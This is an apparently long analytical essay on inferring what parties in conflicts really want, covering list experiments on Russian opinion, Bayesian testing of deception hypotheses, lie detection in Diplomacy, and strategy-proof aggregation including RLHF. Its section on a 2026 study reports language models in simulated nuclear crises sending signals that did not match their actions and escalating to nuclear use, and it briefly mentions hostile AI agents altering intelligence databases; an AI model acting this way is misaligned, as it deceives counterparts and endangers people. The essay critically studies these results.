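| Politician | Survey | Direct question | List experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vladimir Putin | June 2021 | 69% | 46% or 48%, depending on the list |
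| Fidel Castro, former leader of Cuba | March 2021 | 56% | 34% |
| Leonid Brezhnev, former Soviet leader | June 2021 | 61% | 39% |
| Pavel Grudinin, Communist candidate for president | June 2021 | 30% | 18% |

Frye and colleagues attribute these gaps to artificial deflation, a tendency to leave out more items as a list gets longer. Suppose people support 1.10 of three politicians on average, and 84% of them also support Putin. A group shown all four names should then report an average of 1.94. If the longer list makes people overlook 0.15 items on average, they report 1.79, and the estimate of Putin's support falls to 69% even though nobody lied.

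One way to correct for this is to subtract Castro's placebo gap from Putin's gap. In June 2022, four months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the list estimate was 21 points below the direct one for Putin and 14 points below for Castro. The 7-point difference might reflect fear, but the sampling error is large enough that the true difference could easily be zero. With another kind of list, which used statements such as "I am satisfied with my income level" instead of names, the gaps were 29 points for Putin and 31 for Castro, so subtracting the placebo gap leaves no shortfall that fear might explain.

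Frye and colleagues think that Putin was probably about as popular as the polls suggested, though they can't be sure. Otherwise, we would have to assume that Russians hid their views of Castro, Brezhnev and Grudinin but not of Navalny, for whom the list and direct results were similar. If the lists lowered Navalny's result too, he was considerably more popular than the direct results suggested.

This reasoning works only if deflation affects different politicians in roughly the same way, and nobody fully understands what causes it. Careless answering can't be the whole explanation, because people who pick a number at random will average 1.5 on a three-item list and 2 on a four-item list, which pushes every estimate towards 50%. One estimate for Castro in June 2022 was 23%, well below his 54% on the direct question.

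### Support for the war in Ukraine

Chapkovski and Schaub (2022), in *Do Russians tell the truth when they say they support the war*, ran a list experiment on 4 April 2022 with 3,000 Russians who did small paid tasks online. When asked directly, 68% said they supported the actions of the Russian armed forces in Ukraine. The list experiment estimated support at 53%. The respondents were younger and better educated than most Russians, and weighting by age, sex and education changed the figures to 71% and 61%. *Solid support or secret dissent?* (2022), a published article by the same researchers, used different data and found a gap of about 10 points.

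These gaps are no larger than the ones for Castro and Brezhnev, and Chapkovski and Schaub report no placebo test in their first account. We can't simply subtract Castro's gap from theirs, because his was measured in face-to-face interviews. Frye and colleagues note that *Endogenous Popularity* (Buckley, Marquardt and colleagues, 2022) found the opposite error, artificial inflation, in a similar experiment on Putin with online respondents. If the lists on the war had that fault, the gap understates how many people were hiding their opposition.

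The best evidence that some respondents were lying comes from comparing them by their willingness to take risks. Among people who said they avoid risks, support was 66% when they were asked directly and 46% in the list experiment. Among people more willing to take risks, the method made little difference. Fear would produce this pattern, but it isn't obvious that miscounting alone would.

Conformity may matter as well. In a later survey, 87% of those who got most of their news from television said directly that they supported the war, but the list experiment found them no more supportive than other people. Chapkovski and Schaub think this suggests that people were adapting to what they saw as the accepted opinion.

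The list may also have failed to protect some opponents of the war. Its other three items were payments to poor families, same-sex marriage and measures to prevent abortion. Someone who supported none of the four items could answer honestly only by saying zero, which would reveal that they opposed the war. Chapkovski and Schaub accept that careful respondents may still have hidden their views, so true support could have been lower than they estimated.

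Some Russians probably hid their opposition, and many others were probably sincere, but the surveys don't give a reliable figure for either group. They also date from 2022 or earlier, so they are a poor guide to what Russians want now.

### From a percentage to a utility function

Even an accurate percentage of supporters leaves out most of what a mediator needs to know. A Russian who supports the army's actions may prefer a ceasefire tomorrow to another year of fighting, or may want to fight until Ukraine surrenders. A yes-or-no question also gives the same weight to someone who hardly cares about the war and someone who would go to prison over it.

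Trade-off questions can provide some of the missing information. In a conjoint experiment, respondents choose between packages that differ in several ways at once. Suppose an agency asks residents of two districts to choose between a plan that keeps a foreign military base and a plan that closes it. The agency randomly varies how many more hours of electricity a day people would get if the base stayed:

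| Extra electricity if the base stays | District 1: choose to keep the base | District 2: choose to keep the base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27% | 27% |
| 4 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 8 hours | 73% | 52% |
| 12 hours | 88% | 52% |

A simple poll on the base would find 27% support in both districts. The trade-off questions show that a typical resident of district 1 dislikes the base about as much as they would like four more hours of electricity. This result doesn't depend on how consistently people choose, because a higher consistency parameter in the logit model would shrink the estimated value of the electricity and dislike of the base by the same proportion.

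In district 2, almost half of the residents reject the base however much electricity the plan offers. They may object on principle, or they may not believe that the electricity would arrive. A mediator who saw only the first two rows might offer both districts a little more than four hours and be surprised to win over hardly anyone else in district 2. The agency can find out which explanation is right by asking the people who refuse whether they trust the promise, and by including a plan in which the electricity comes before the decision on the base.

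Packages also let respondents support keeping the base without openly admitting it, because they can say they chose the package for the electricity. But the questions are hypothetical, and residents who think the agency will act on their answers may exaggerate how much compensation they need. The agency should therefore compare the answers with choices that have real consequences for the people making them, such as whether families move closer to the base or further away. Even accurate answers show only how each person weighs the base against other things they want, not whether it matters more to them than to their neighbour.

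## Testing an estimate, and how well people and AI systems do

An observer can test an estimate without learning what the party privately wants, because a good estimate should predict what the party does next. The test works only if the observer writes down the predictions before the party acts and compares them with those of a rival estimate.

### Scoring rival explanations

Suppose the government that holds the disputed province announces that it will share the administration with its neighbour. An analyst writes down two explanations. On the sincere reading, the government wants the deal. On the deceptive reading, it means to keep the whole province and is talking to gain time until reinforcements arrive. The analyst then lists three things the government might do in the next two months, with a probability for each on each reading. All three happen:

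| Later act | Sincere reading | Deceptive reading |
|---|---|---|
| Admits foreign monitors | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Releases prisoners | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Moves another brigade into the province | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| All three (product) | 0.098 | 0.21 |

The evidence favours deception by 0.21 to 0.098, or about 2 to 1. An analyst who began with a 30% probability of deception should now put it at 48%. Multiplying the probabilities is correct only if each one takes the earlier acts into account. A government that has admitted monitors may also be more likely to release prisoners, so the second row should give the probability of a release once the monitors are in.

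Analysts have to write down their probabilities before an act occurs, because afterward they can adjust them to fit the reading they prefer. After two acts the sincere reading was ahead, by 0.49 to 0.30, and the brigade's arrival then put the other reading ahead. An analyst who liked the sincere reading might have called the brigade a routine rotation after it arrived and given its arrival a probability of 0.5 under that reading. The sincere reading would then have stayed ahead, by 0.245 to 0.21.

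Deception can explain the evidence better than sincerity does and still not be the best explanation. Perhaps the president wants the deal and the army chief doesn't. If a divided government would do each of the three things with probability 0.6, the product is 0.216, slightly higher than for deception. To tell a divided government from a deceptive one, the analyst needs an event that is more likely under one explanation than the other, such as the brigade staying after the president publicly orders it out.

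A general suspicion of deception predicts little because it can explain anything the government does. If the government admits monitors, that can be explained as a show, and a refusal can be explained as hiding something. The probabilities of admitting and refusing must add up to 1, so a hypothesis that fits both equally well gives each only 0.5. Three such predictions multiply to 0.125, which is less than 1.3 times the figure for the sincere reading. The deceptive reading in the table does better because it specifies what the government is hiding and what it is waiting for, though it would have done worse than the sincere reading if the brigade had stayed at home.

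### Analysis of competing hypotheses

Intelligence agencies teach a related procedure, which the former CIA analyst Richards Heuer set out in eight steps in *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*. The analyst lists the hypotheses and the evidence, marks in a grid whether each item is consistent with each hypothesis, and removes items that fit them all. The analyst then ranks the hypotheses by how little evidence contradicts them and checks whether the ranking depends on a few items that might be wrong or planted. The final report covers all the hypotheses and names future events that would change the conclusion.

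For a long time hardly anyone tested the technique, though Heuer called it proven. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, compared analysts who had just learned it with colleagues from the same cohort who hadn't. The analysts who used it gave less coherent and marginally less accurate probabilities. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, examined how the fifty analysts in this experiment had used the information and found that those using the technique were less likely to take account of base rates.

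The technique itself may be partly to blame. Dhami and colleagues point out that it neglects supporting evidence and can depart from Bayes' rule when some hypotheses start out much more likely than others. In the province example, the grid favours deception because the brigade contradicts the sincere reading and nothing contradicts the deceptive one. But if only 10% of such offers are deceptive, the evidence raises the probability that this one is deceptive to only 19% under Bayes' rule.

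Karvetski and Mandel (2023), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, used a harder task, with sources of varying reliability, and again found no advantage. In the 2018 experiment, Mandel and colleagues did cut the average error by 61% with a simpler method. They adjusted each analyst's probabilities to add up correctly, then averaged them across analysts.

These experiments used artificial problems in which the researchers supplied the hypotheses. An analyst studying Iraq in 2002 had to think of the right hypothesis first, and a procedure that makes people list alternatives might still help with that. But the results are a good reason not to use the grid to produce the final probabilities.

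### How well people detect lies

On average, people are only slightly better than chance at telling lies from truths, though officials who have met a foreign leader often believe they can tell whether he was sincere. Bond and DePaulo (2006), in *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, combined results from 206 documents and 24,483 judges, who had to tell lies from truths in real time without special training or equipment. The judges were right 54% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. They correctly identified 47% of the lies and mistook 39% of the truths for lies.

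A verdict of "lie" therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.47 to 0.39, or about 1.2, which would raise an observer's estimate that the speaker is lying from 50% to 55%. Experts did no better than other people. Bond and DePaulo also found that speakers look more deceptive when they badly want people to believe them, so a sincere foreign minister trying to prevent a war might look like a liar.

The 54% figure comes from experiments in which about half of the statements were lies. *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) re-examines what that choice implies. If only 10% of the statements were lies, just 12% of those the same judges called lies would actually be lies. Where most statements are true, acting on these judgments would mostly mean punishing honest people.

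### Lies in a negotiation game

Researchers can rarely check whether a real negotiator was lying, but they can ask the players of a game. In Diplomacy, seven players compete for control of Europe. They negotiate in private, then reveal their orders at the same time, and they don't have to keep their promises. Peskov and colleagues (2020), in *It Takes Two to Lie*, collected 17,289 messages from 12 games. Senders recorded whether each message was truthful, and receivers recorded whether they believed it. About 5% of the messages were lies.

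A 2020 program that used the conversation and the balance of power between the two players predicted lies nearly as well as the players did. This reflects the difficulty of the task more than the quality of the program. *Should I Trust You?* (Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found in a later comparison that the program caught only 17% of the lies, so the players had probably missed most of them too.

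Wongkamjan and colleagues looked for offers that are too good to be true. They used Cicero, a program that plays Diplomacy at a human level and can estimate what a position will be worth to each player after any set of orders. Suppose Austria promises Italy support if Italy moves an army. Italy's position would be worth 10 if it kept to its own plan, 14 if it moved and Austria kept its promise, and 5 if it moved and Austria attacked. If Austria attacks, its own position is worth 12 if Italy has moved and 9 if it hasn't. The method calculates three numbers:

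- The bait is what Italy would gain by accepting an honest offer, here 14 − 10 = 4.
- The switch is what Italy would lose if Austria broke its promise, here 14 − 5 = 9.
- The edge is what a treacherous Austria gains because Italy believed it, here 12 − 9 = 3.

A small neural network combines these numbers with the wording of the message. The researchers tested it on 1,000 messages, 80 of which were lies, and compared it with a language model that saw the message, the board and the moves Cicero expected:

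| Method | Lies caught | Warnings that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Language model judging the message directly | 55% | about 10% |
| Language model counting mismatches with the expected moves | 7% | 15% |
| Bait, switch and edge, with the wording | 24% | 95% |

The direct language model flagged almost half of all messages, including 55% of the lies and 45% of the truths. Its likelihood ratio of 1.2 is the same as that of Bond and DePaulo's human judges. The model was the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, a small model from 2024, so we can infer little from this result about the leading models of 2026.

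The new method gave only 20 warnings, and 19 were correct. A player should take such a warning seriously but shouldn't be reassured by the lack of one, because 61 of the 980 messages without a warning (6%) were also lies, compared with 8% of all messages. Most of the lies the method missed contained no explicit proposal for a move, so it had nothing to calculate.

Precision was lower in a second set of games, which included both human players and Cicero. Reviewers compared senders' promises with their orders and judged 73% of the warnings correct. A broken promise is an imperfect sign of a lie, and *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024) points out that some top Diplomacy players deceive others without saying anything untrue. Labels can also miss lies, and *PU-Lie* (2025), which describes another detector for the 2020 messages, treats those without a lie label as a mixture of truths and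 lies.

Bait, switch and edge would be difficult to use on a government. Every Diplomacy player wants the same thing, so only their plans are secret. To calculate a government's edge, an observer would need its utility function, which is what the observer is trying to find out. The observer could still calculate the edge separately for each type on the list, as when judging what a statement is worth.

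### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had language models play the leaders of two nuclear powers. The three models were GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and a preview version of Gemini 3 Flash, and newer models have since replaced all of them. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. Nine games had no deadline except a 40-turn limit, and the other twelve had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns.

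In each turn, a model assessed the situation and its opponent, predicted the opponent's next action, and then chose a public signal and an action, which didn't have to match. The options ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The models saw only verbal descriptions, but Payne gave each option a number, up to 1,000 for all-out war. An action matched its signal if their numbers were within 50 points.

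| Model | Actions that matched the signal | Average forecasting error | Forecasts within 50 points | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 72% | 85 points | 66% | Almost none in either direction |
| GPT-5.2 | 75% | 97 points | 59% | Expected too little aggression |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50% | 149 points | 51% | Expected too much aggression |

Claude's signals were fairly reliable at low levels of conflict, where 84% of its actions matched them. At levels from 200 to 500, 70% of its actions went further than it had announced. An opponent that relied on Claude's overall match rate would have trusted it too much when its signals were least reliable. Payne found that opponents failed to adapt to this pattern, although their record of recent turns showed it.

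Payne treats the mismatches as deception, but the design makes this hard to establish. The opponent saw each signal together with the action, after the turn was over, so a false signal couldn't mislead the opponent about that turn's move and could only affect the model's reputation. Random accidents also made some actions more extreme than the model had chosen. At least one of Payne's comparisons of signals with actions uses the action's level after any accident, so some of the mismatches may be accidental.

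The forecasting results are also hard to compare, because the models faced different opponents. GPT-5.2's game against itself lasted 40 turns, and neither side went beyond nuclear signalling. Those turns were probably easy to predict, and they may account for more than a quarter of GPT-5.2's forecasts. A useful benchmark would be a rule that always predicts the opponent will repeat its last action.

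### A deadline changes the opponent

Against other models, GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games without a deadline and won six of eight with one. Its average action level rose from 78 to 200 when there was a deadline. In one game with a 20-turn limit, Gemini noted on turn 19 that GPT-5.2 often did less than it said it would, and predicted an all-out conventional effort. GPT-5.2 instead chose a nuclear campaign at level 725, which an accident turned into all-out war.

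GPT-5.2's signal that turn was 725, the same level it chose. Its stated reasoning was that it was behind on territory and had almost no time left. Payne says it exploited its reputation for restraint, but the deadline is enough to explain the change without assuming that the earlier restraint was a trick. A party's past restraint is weak evidence about what it will do once waiting means certain defeat.

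In another game, Claude wrote that desperation might override GPT-5.2's limits on nuclear use, then predicted only a nuclear demonstration. GPT-5.2 instead threatened a strategic nuclear attack. Payne concludes that the models could identify a danger without acting on it. That may be right, but the models had to name only the most likely action and rate their confidence as high, medium or low. A model that gave the worse outcome a 30% chance would have made the same forecast as one that gave it no chance. A probability for each action would have shown the difference.

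### What games can't show about real crises

Payne's models used nuclear weapons in 95% of the games and never chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. We can't infer from this how often they would recommend nuclear war to a real president, because whichever side escalated further gained territory, the scenarios presented backing down as disastrous, and no real lives were at stake. No humans played under the same rules, so we also can't tell how much of the aggression came from the models and how much from the game.

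The game also reveals little about whether a model can infer hidden aims. Both sides were playing to win territory, and each received a description of the other leader. GPT-5.2 cited that description when it called its opponent erratic, so it may have just been repeating what it was told. The models did have to learn how their opponents behaved, but predicting an opponent's next move is a different skill from learning what a government would accept. Payne also cites a 2024 study by Max Lamparth and colleagues, who compared an earlier generation of models with national security experts in a simulated US-China crisis. Those models were more aggressive than the experts and couldn't represent meaningful differences between opponents.

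Researchers have a record of what the players intended in both games, which they rarely have in real crises. The Diplomacy results show that a machine can detect some lies if it knows what everyone wants, and Payne's results show that language models can often predict an opponent under fixed rules. We can't infer from either result how accurate such systems would be with a government that has spent years preparing a deception.

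A more relevant test would use real events from after the model's training data ends, so that it can't recall them. Researchers would give the model the reports available on a certain date and the rival explanations, and ask for the probability of each later act, as in the example of the province. They could score human analysts on the same events. This would show whether the model's estimates are good enough to predict what a government does, though it would not reveal the government's true aims.

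### When the evidence itself may be false

All of these tests assume that the observer knows what happened, but officials are becoming less sure of this. *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict* (Tucker, 2026) reported in August that US officials consider the information environment much less transparent than it used to be and expect AI to make it worse. According to RBC-Ukraine's summary of the article, *Військові США більше не знають, чому вірити*, Admiral Frank Bradley, who commands US special operations forces, warned that AI-generated material could cast doubt on any data and said that his own staff had encountered AI pranks. The summary also reports that counter-intelligence officials said AI had made large-scale disinformation possible and that people could now forge any digital trace.

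The Cipher Brief's opinion piece *Iran Is Building the Disinformation Architecture of the Future* describes false evidence in a war. According to the piece, generated pictures of a burning American aircraft carrier were spreading online within hours of the US and Israeli strikes on Iran on 28 February 2026, and altered satellite images led the Pentagon to respond. Its author wants governments to take the threat more seriously but gives no evidence of how many people believed the pictures.

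We can calculate how much the possibility of forgery weakens a photograph as evidence. Suppose a satellite photograph of rocket launchers near a border appears online. A genuine photograph would appear with probability 0.8 if an attack was coming and 0.05 if not, so the likelihood ratio is 16. Suppose there is also a 30% chance that someone would publish a convincing fake in either case. The probabilities of seeing such a photograph, real or fake, rise to 0.86 and 0.335, and the ratio falls to about 2.6. An observer who started at even odds would be 72% sure of an attack instead of 94%.

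A genuine photograph may lose most of its value because the observer can't tell it from a fake. This also lets a party caught preparing an attack dismiss real photographs as AI-generated, an advantage The Cipher Brief calls the liar's dividend.

Easier forgery also makes agreement between sources less convincing. If one forger produced a photograph, a recorded phone call and a leaked order that agree, the observer should count them as one source, like the ministers' claims from a single briefing paper. Forging a consistent story used to take an effort like the Allies' creation of a fictional army in 1944. When a few people with a computer can do it, pictures and recordings become more like cheap talk.

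Observers can respond by giving more weight to evidence that is still hard to fake, such as what their own inspectors saw or rockets a group has handed over. They can also ask how each item reached them before counting it as independent. They also need to protect their own files. According to RBC-Ukraine, Bradley considers it a key challenge to defend intelligence databases against hostile AI agents that could change information from the inside unnoticed. An analyst who keeps a separate copy of the original reports and the predictions made from them can at least check whether the record has changed.

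## Turning estimates into ethical weights

A well-tested estimate helps an observer predict what a party will do, but it doesn't determine how much that party's gains and losses should count relative to anyone else's. An agency with one aid convoy for two hungry districts needs a way to combine its estimates of what each district wants. Once the districts know the method, they have a new reason to misrepresent what they want.

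### Harsanyi's case for adding utilities

The economist John Harsanyi gave two arguments for adding people's utilities together. In the first, from 1953, we imagine choosing between two plans when we have an equal chance of becoming anyone they affect, and would take on that person's tastes as well as their position. Someone who chooses rationally among gambles would pick the plan with the higher average utility. If both plans affect the same people, that plan also has the higher total.

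The second argument is Harsanyi's 1955 theorem. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) uses it to justify weighted sums for machines whose decisions affect many people. Harsanyi assumed that each person's preferences and the observer's ranking of plans satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions. He also assumed that if everyone affected is indifferent between two plans, the observer is too. The observer must then rank plans by a weighted sum of the individual utilities.

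For example, suppose a full load of food is worth 1 to either of two villages, half a load 0.5 and nothing 0. A coin toss for the full load is worth 0.5 to each village, the same as half a load, so the observer has to be indifferent between tossing the coin and dividing the food equally. The observer also has to value the toss at the average of its two unequal results, and so can't give an equal division extra value for being equal. Equal division is still better if half a load is worth more than 0.5 to each village, as it probably would be to hungry people.

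Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that tossing the coin and giving the load to the first village have equal value in a sum, although only the toss gives the second village a chance of getting it. An agency can accommodate this objection by tossing a coin whenever two plans come out equal. Amartya Sen's objection is harder to meet. The utilities in the theorem describe choices among gambles, so they partly reflect willingness to take risks, and their sum may not measure total well-being. The theorem also doesn't fix the weights, so an observer who counts the government's utility twice satisfies it just as well as one who counts everyone's once.

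### Comparing one person's gain with another's

To set the weights, the observer has to decide how much a gain to one person matters compared with a gain to another. In the 1930s the economist Lionel Robbins argued that no observation could establish this, and that such comparisons therefore express a value judgement. Harsanyi replied that people compare each other's gains all the time, as when they decide which of two friends needs a present more. He thought it reasonable to assume that people react alike to similar situations, once we allow for differences such as taste and upbringing.

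That assumption is plausible for hunger and pain, but it helps much less in deciding whether a nationalist suffers more from losing a province than a farmer does from losing a house.

Public agencies already use exchange rates of this kind. *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (Eckersley, 2019) describes two. Britain's National Health Service counts the years of life that a treatment adds, adjusted for their quality. The US Environmental Protection Agency values a lower risk of death by what people would pay for it. Willingness to pay would be a poor choice for a convoy, because people with more money can pay more. Counting quality-adjusted years treats a year of one child's life like a year of another's, but it ignores everything a government or an armed group wants apart from health.

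The observer also has to count people, not just parties. In Harsanyi's first argument, the observer is as likely to be any given resident as any given commander, so a district of 50,000 people should normally outweigh a council of twenty. Giving each negotiating party equal weight is a different ethical choice, and it may be built into a machine without anyone noticing.

### A convoy that can go north or south

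Suppose an observer has solved these problems and knows what each destination is worth to all the members of each party, on a common scale:

| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Residents | 70 | 40 |
| Government | 40 | 60 |
| Armed group | 50 | 45 |
| Total | 160 | 145 |
| Total if the government reports 0 and 100 | 120 | 185 |

The convoy should go north. But if a machine adds up what the parties report, the government can send it south by reporting 0 for north and 100 for south. The government gains 20 units and the other two parties lose 35.

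One remedy is to rescale each party's report so that its worst option counts as 0 and its best as 1. Exaggeration then has no effect. With two options, this is the same as a majority vote. The residents and the armed group each give north a 1, the government gives south a 1, and north wins 2 to 1.

The vote doesn't count how strongly each party feels. Suppose the government's report of 0 and 100 was true, because people in the south have run out of food. South would then be better by 65 units, but north would still win the vote 2 to 1.

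A machine could instead keep the numbers and allow for exaggeration. If the government exaggerated, north is better by 15 units, and if it was honest, south is better by 65. Let p be the probability that it exaggerated. Choosing north is better on average only if

15p > 65(1 − p)

which means that p has to be above 65/80, or about 81%.

Now suppose past experience suggests that 90% of such reports are exaggerated. The machine sends the convoy north every time. This is the best policy on average, but one government in ten is telling the truth, and overruling an honest government loses 65 units each time. Distrust can lead the machine to disregard a party's real need, and the party can't fix this by protesting more loudly, since one that was exaggerating would protest too.

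If an independent count of malnourished children in the south gives a result four times as likely when the need is real as when it is exaggerated, the probability of exaggeration falls from 90% to 69%, and the machine should send the convoy south. Any evidence with a likelihood ratio above about 2.1 would be enough to justify this. An agency would therefore do better to pay for such a count than to refine its general estimate of how often governments exaggerate.

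### Rules that no party can exploit

A decision rule is strategy-proof if no party ever gains by misreporting its preferences. The majority vote between north and south is strategy-proof, but rescaling stops working once there is a third option. Suppose the agency may also cancel the convoy, which is worth 0 to the residents, 35 to the government and 40 to the armed group. After rescaling, the honest reports are:

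| | North | South | Cancel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residents | 1 | 0.57 | 0 |
| Government | 0.2 | 1 | 0 |
| Armed group | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Total | 2.2 | 2.07 | 0 |

North wins. But if the government claims that sending the convoy north is no better for it than cancelling, its 0.2 becomes 0, and south wins by 2.07 to 2. A small lie is enough to change the result, even with the rescaling.

Allan Gibbard in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 proved that no formula can solve this problem in general. Suppose a rule always picks one option, at least three options can win, and the parties may have any preferences. If the rule is strategy-proof, meaning that no party can ever gain by misreporting its preferences, then one particular party always gets its favourite, which makes the rule a dictatorship.

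Each condition suggests a way to remove the incentive to lie. An agency can limit the choice to two options, though whoever picks the two then has much of the power. It can also draw one party at random and follow that party's wishes. Nobody then gains by lying, because a party's report matters only if that party is drawn, in which case it gets whatever it asks for. The convoy would go north two times out of three, for an average total of 155 instead of 160.

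Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that such a lottery can do far worse. Suppose a road would bring nine villages a gain of 1 each but destroy the tenth village's only well, a loss of 100. Under a random draw, the road would be built nine times out of ten.

The third way out is to restrict the preferences. Suppose the agency can divide 100 trucks between the districts, and each party likes a division less the further it is from its ideal number for the north. The residents want 80 trucks in the north, the armed group 60 and the government 30. If the agency used the average, 57, the government could bring it down to 47 by asking for 0. If the agency used the median, 60, asking for 0 would change nothing, and asking for more than 60 would only move the result further from the 30 the government wants. But the median, too, takes no account of how strongly a party feels.

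### Why payments rarely suit war

Economists often use payments to encourage honest reports while still counting how strongly each party wants an outcome. In the best-known scheme, named after William Vickrey, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves, each party pays for the loss that its report causes the others. If the government's report moves the convoy south, the other two parties lose 35 units, so the government pays 35. A government that gains only 20 from the move does better by telling the truth. A government whose people are starving gains 100, so it is still better off after paying. The payment therefore distinguishes severe need from exaggeration, which the majority vote does not.

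The same rule has a bad result when everyone is honest, because it charges only the residents, who are the hungriest. Without them, south would win by 105 to 90. Their report moves the convoy north, which leaves the others 15 worse off, so the residents have to pay 15.

It also assumes that money is worth the same to everyone. In *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) leave payments out of their model and note that willingness to pay is a poor guide to utility when wealth is unequal. In a war, a government with oil revenue could pay for the convoy route it wanted, and nobody could make an armed group pay what it owed. Some people would be insulted by being asked to pay, as some Iranians were by the offer of money over their nuclear programme.

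Small payments might work better for collecting opinions. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes schemes that reward people for truthful answers even when nobody can check the answers, partly by comparing them with other people's. But a few dollars won't persuade someone to be honest if a lie could bring a food convoy to their village.

### Preferences revealed through work

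Even without payments, lying may also hurt the liar if people reveal their preferences by doing something that matters to them. In an assistance game, a machine works for a person and has to learn what the person wants. The two share a goal, so the person has no reason to mislead the machine. Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020), in a July paper also called *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, extended the model to several people. The machine tries to maximise the sum of their utilities, but each person cares only about their own, so the temptation to exaggerate returns.

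In the later paper, Fickinger and colleagues show how easily people can exploit a standard form of inverse reinforcement learning, in which the machine matches the average behaviour of everyone it watches. Suppose one villager never works on wells, and a second wants the machine to spend half its time on them. The second can get this result by spending all his time on wells, which brings the average to one half. Even in more complicated cases, a computer can quickly find the best misleading behaviour, so the difficulty of the calculation does not prevent this kind of manipulation.

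Suppose a villager plants her own field before the machine plants a common one. Wheat is worth 3 to her and beans 2, and all utilities are whole numbers no higher than 3. If she plants beans to influence the machine, she loses at least 1 on her own field and can gain at most 3 on the common one. If her own field matters more than three times as much to her as the common one, she can't gain by misleading the machine, whatever rule it follows. Fickinger and colleagues call a mechanism collegial if people earn enough of their rewards through their own work to keep them honest.

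The requirement can be hard to meet. If utilities don't have to be whole numbers, someone who is almost indifferent between wheat and beans can mislead the machine at almost no loss to herself. In one simulation, a person had reason to be honest only when her own work counted more than a hundred times as much as the machine's.

Making voters carry out their votes as work still discourages lying when the work counts only as much as the final result. Suppose three voters choose among three options, which one voter values at 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. The other two vote for her second and third choices. If she votes honestly, the result is a three-way tie, worth 1/3 to her on average, so switching to her second choice would gain her about 0.07. But she would also lose 0.1 by doing the work for her second choice instead of her first, so she stays honest. Fickinger and colleagues calculate that a voter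 could gain by lying under 1/3 of possible preferences without the work, and under 1/9 with it.

Even when people choose their work honestly, their choices may reveal too little about their preferences. If one person values three projects at 0.6, 0.4 and 0, and another values them at 0, 0.4 and 0.6, the second project has the highest total, but neither would choose to work on it. Fickinger and colleagues therefore propose a second mechanism in which people work on one project after another and get credit only for projects they haven't already chosen. This reveals each person's full ranking, but not how strongly they prefer one project to another.

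Both papers assume that everyone's utilities share a common scale. In the voting example and in the July model, each person's utilities add up to 1, so a starving resident and a comfortable official have the same total to distribute.

The method seems best suited to residents of a fairly safe area, who repair their own wells and plant their own fields whether or not a machine is watching. It is less suited to an armed group, which has the means to do some misleading work to gain a convoy or a ceasefire. It can also miss the people in greatest need. A family without seed can't show what it would have planted, and a family that stays away from its fields may be afraid of mines.

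### Strategy-proof learning from human feedback

Developers of language models face a similar problem. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people called labellers compare pairs of a model's answers. The developers fit a reward function to these choices and train the model to score well on it. If labellers disagree, the reward function has to combine their preferences somehow.

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that, under ideal conditions, the usual method ranks answers as the Borda rule does. That rule gives an option one point each time a party ranks it above another option. In the convoy example with three options, north would get 5 points and south 4. If the government falsely ranked cancelling above north, north and south would tie at 4. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) accordingly treats labellers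 as people who may misreport their preferences to steer the model once they understand the rule.

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) proves that a single dishonest labeller can ruin the result of an existing method in the worst case. One of its examples can be restated as a choice between two supply plans. The first labeller values only food and the second only medicine. Plan A provides 0.5 units of each, and plan B provides 0.75 units of food and no medicine. Plan A has the higher total value, 1 to 0.75. But the first labeller can answer as if she disliked medicine as much as the second labeller likes it. Medicine then cancels out of the sum, and plan B wins, 0.75 to 0.5.

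Making the method strategy-proof can reduce the total value it achieves. Using the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, Kleine Buening and colleagues show that with k labellers and no further assumptions, a strategy-proof method can guarantee at most 1/k of the best possible total. Suppose one of three labellers is a dictator, meaning that her preference alone decides the outcome. Plan A is worth 1 to her and 0 to the others, while plan B is worth 0.99 to her and 1 to each of the others. She chooses A, for a total of 1 instead of 2.99.

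To get around this limit, Kleine Buening and colleagues estimate how much each labeller values each feature of an outcome, such as food or medicine, and take the median for each feature. Because the estimates are uncertain, their algorithm picks the plan that does best under the most pessimistic values consistent with the data. A labeller can still gain a little by lying, but this gain shrinks as each labeller makes more comparisons. With many labellers and enough data, the plan's total value to the labellers also approaches the highest possible.

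The proof assumes that every feature can vary independently, so that more food never means less medicine. A convoy with a fixed number of trucks violates this assumption. The proof's guarantee also improves with the number of labellers, and three parties are too few to rely on it.

*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) only limits how much a group can gain by misreporting. That may be a better goal for an aid agency too, because a rule that allows minor misreporting can still take large needs into account.

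Wojtowicz and colleagues suggest another safeguard, a minimum level of welfare for each person. The machine maximises total welfare while keeping everyone at or above that minimum, which amounts to giving extra weight to anyone who would otherwise fall below it. They tested this on the preferences of 2,387 people who had compared language models' answers. Without a minimum, maximising total welfare, ordinary learning from feedback and a strategy-proof lottery all left some people worse off than if the model had picked its answers at random. A minimum prevented this but lowered average welfare, and a small number of people accounted for most of the reduction.

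In the convoy example, a minimum of 30 for each party would protect a government whose people are starving, because north would be worth 0 to it. But a comfortable government could claim that north is worth 0 to it and get the same protection. The agency should therefore tie the minimum to something it can measure, such as how many days of food a district has.

### Should cruel preferences count?

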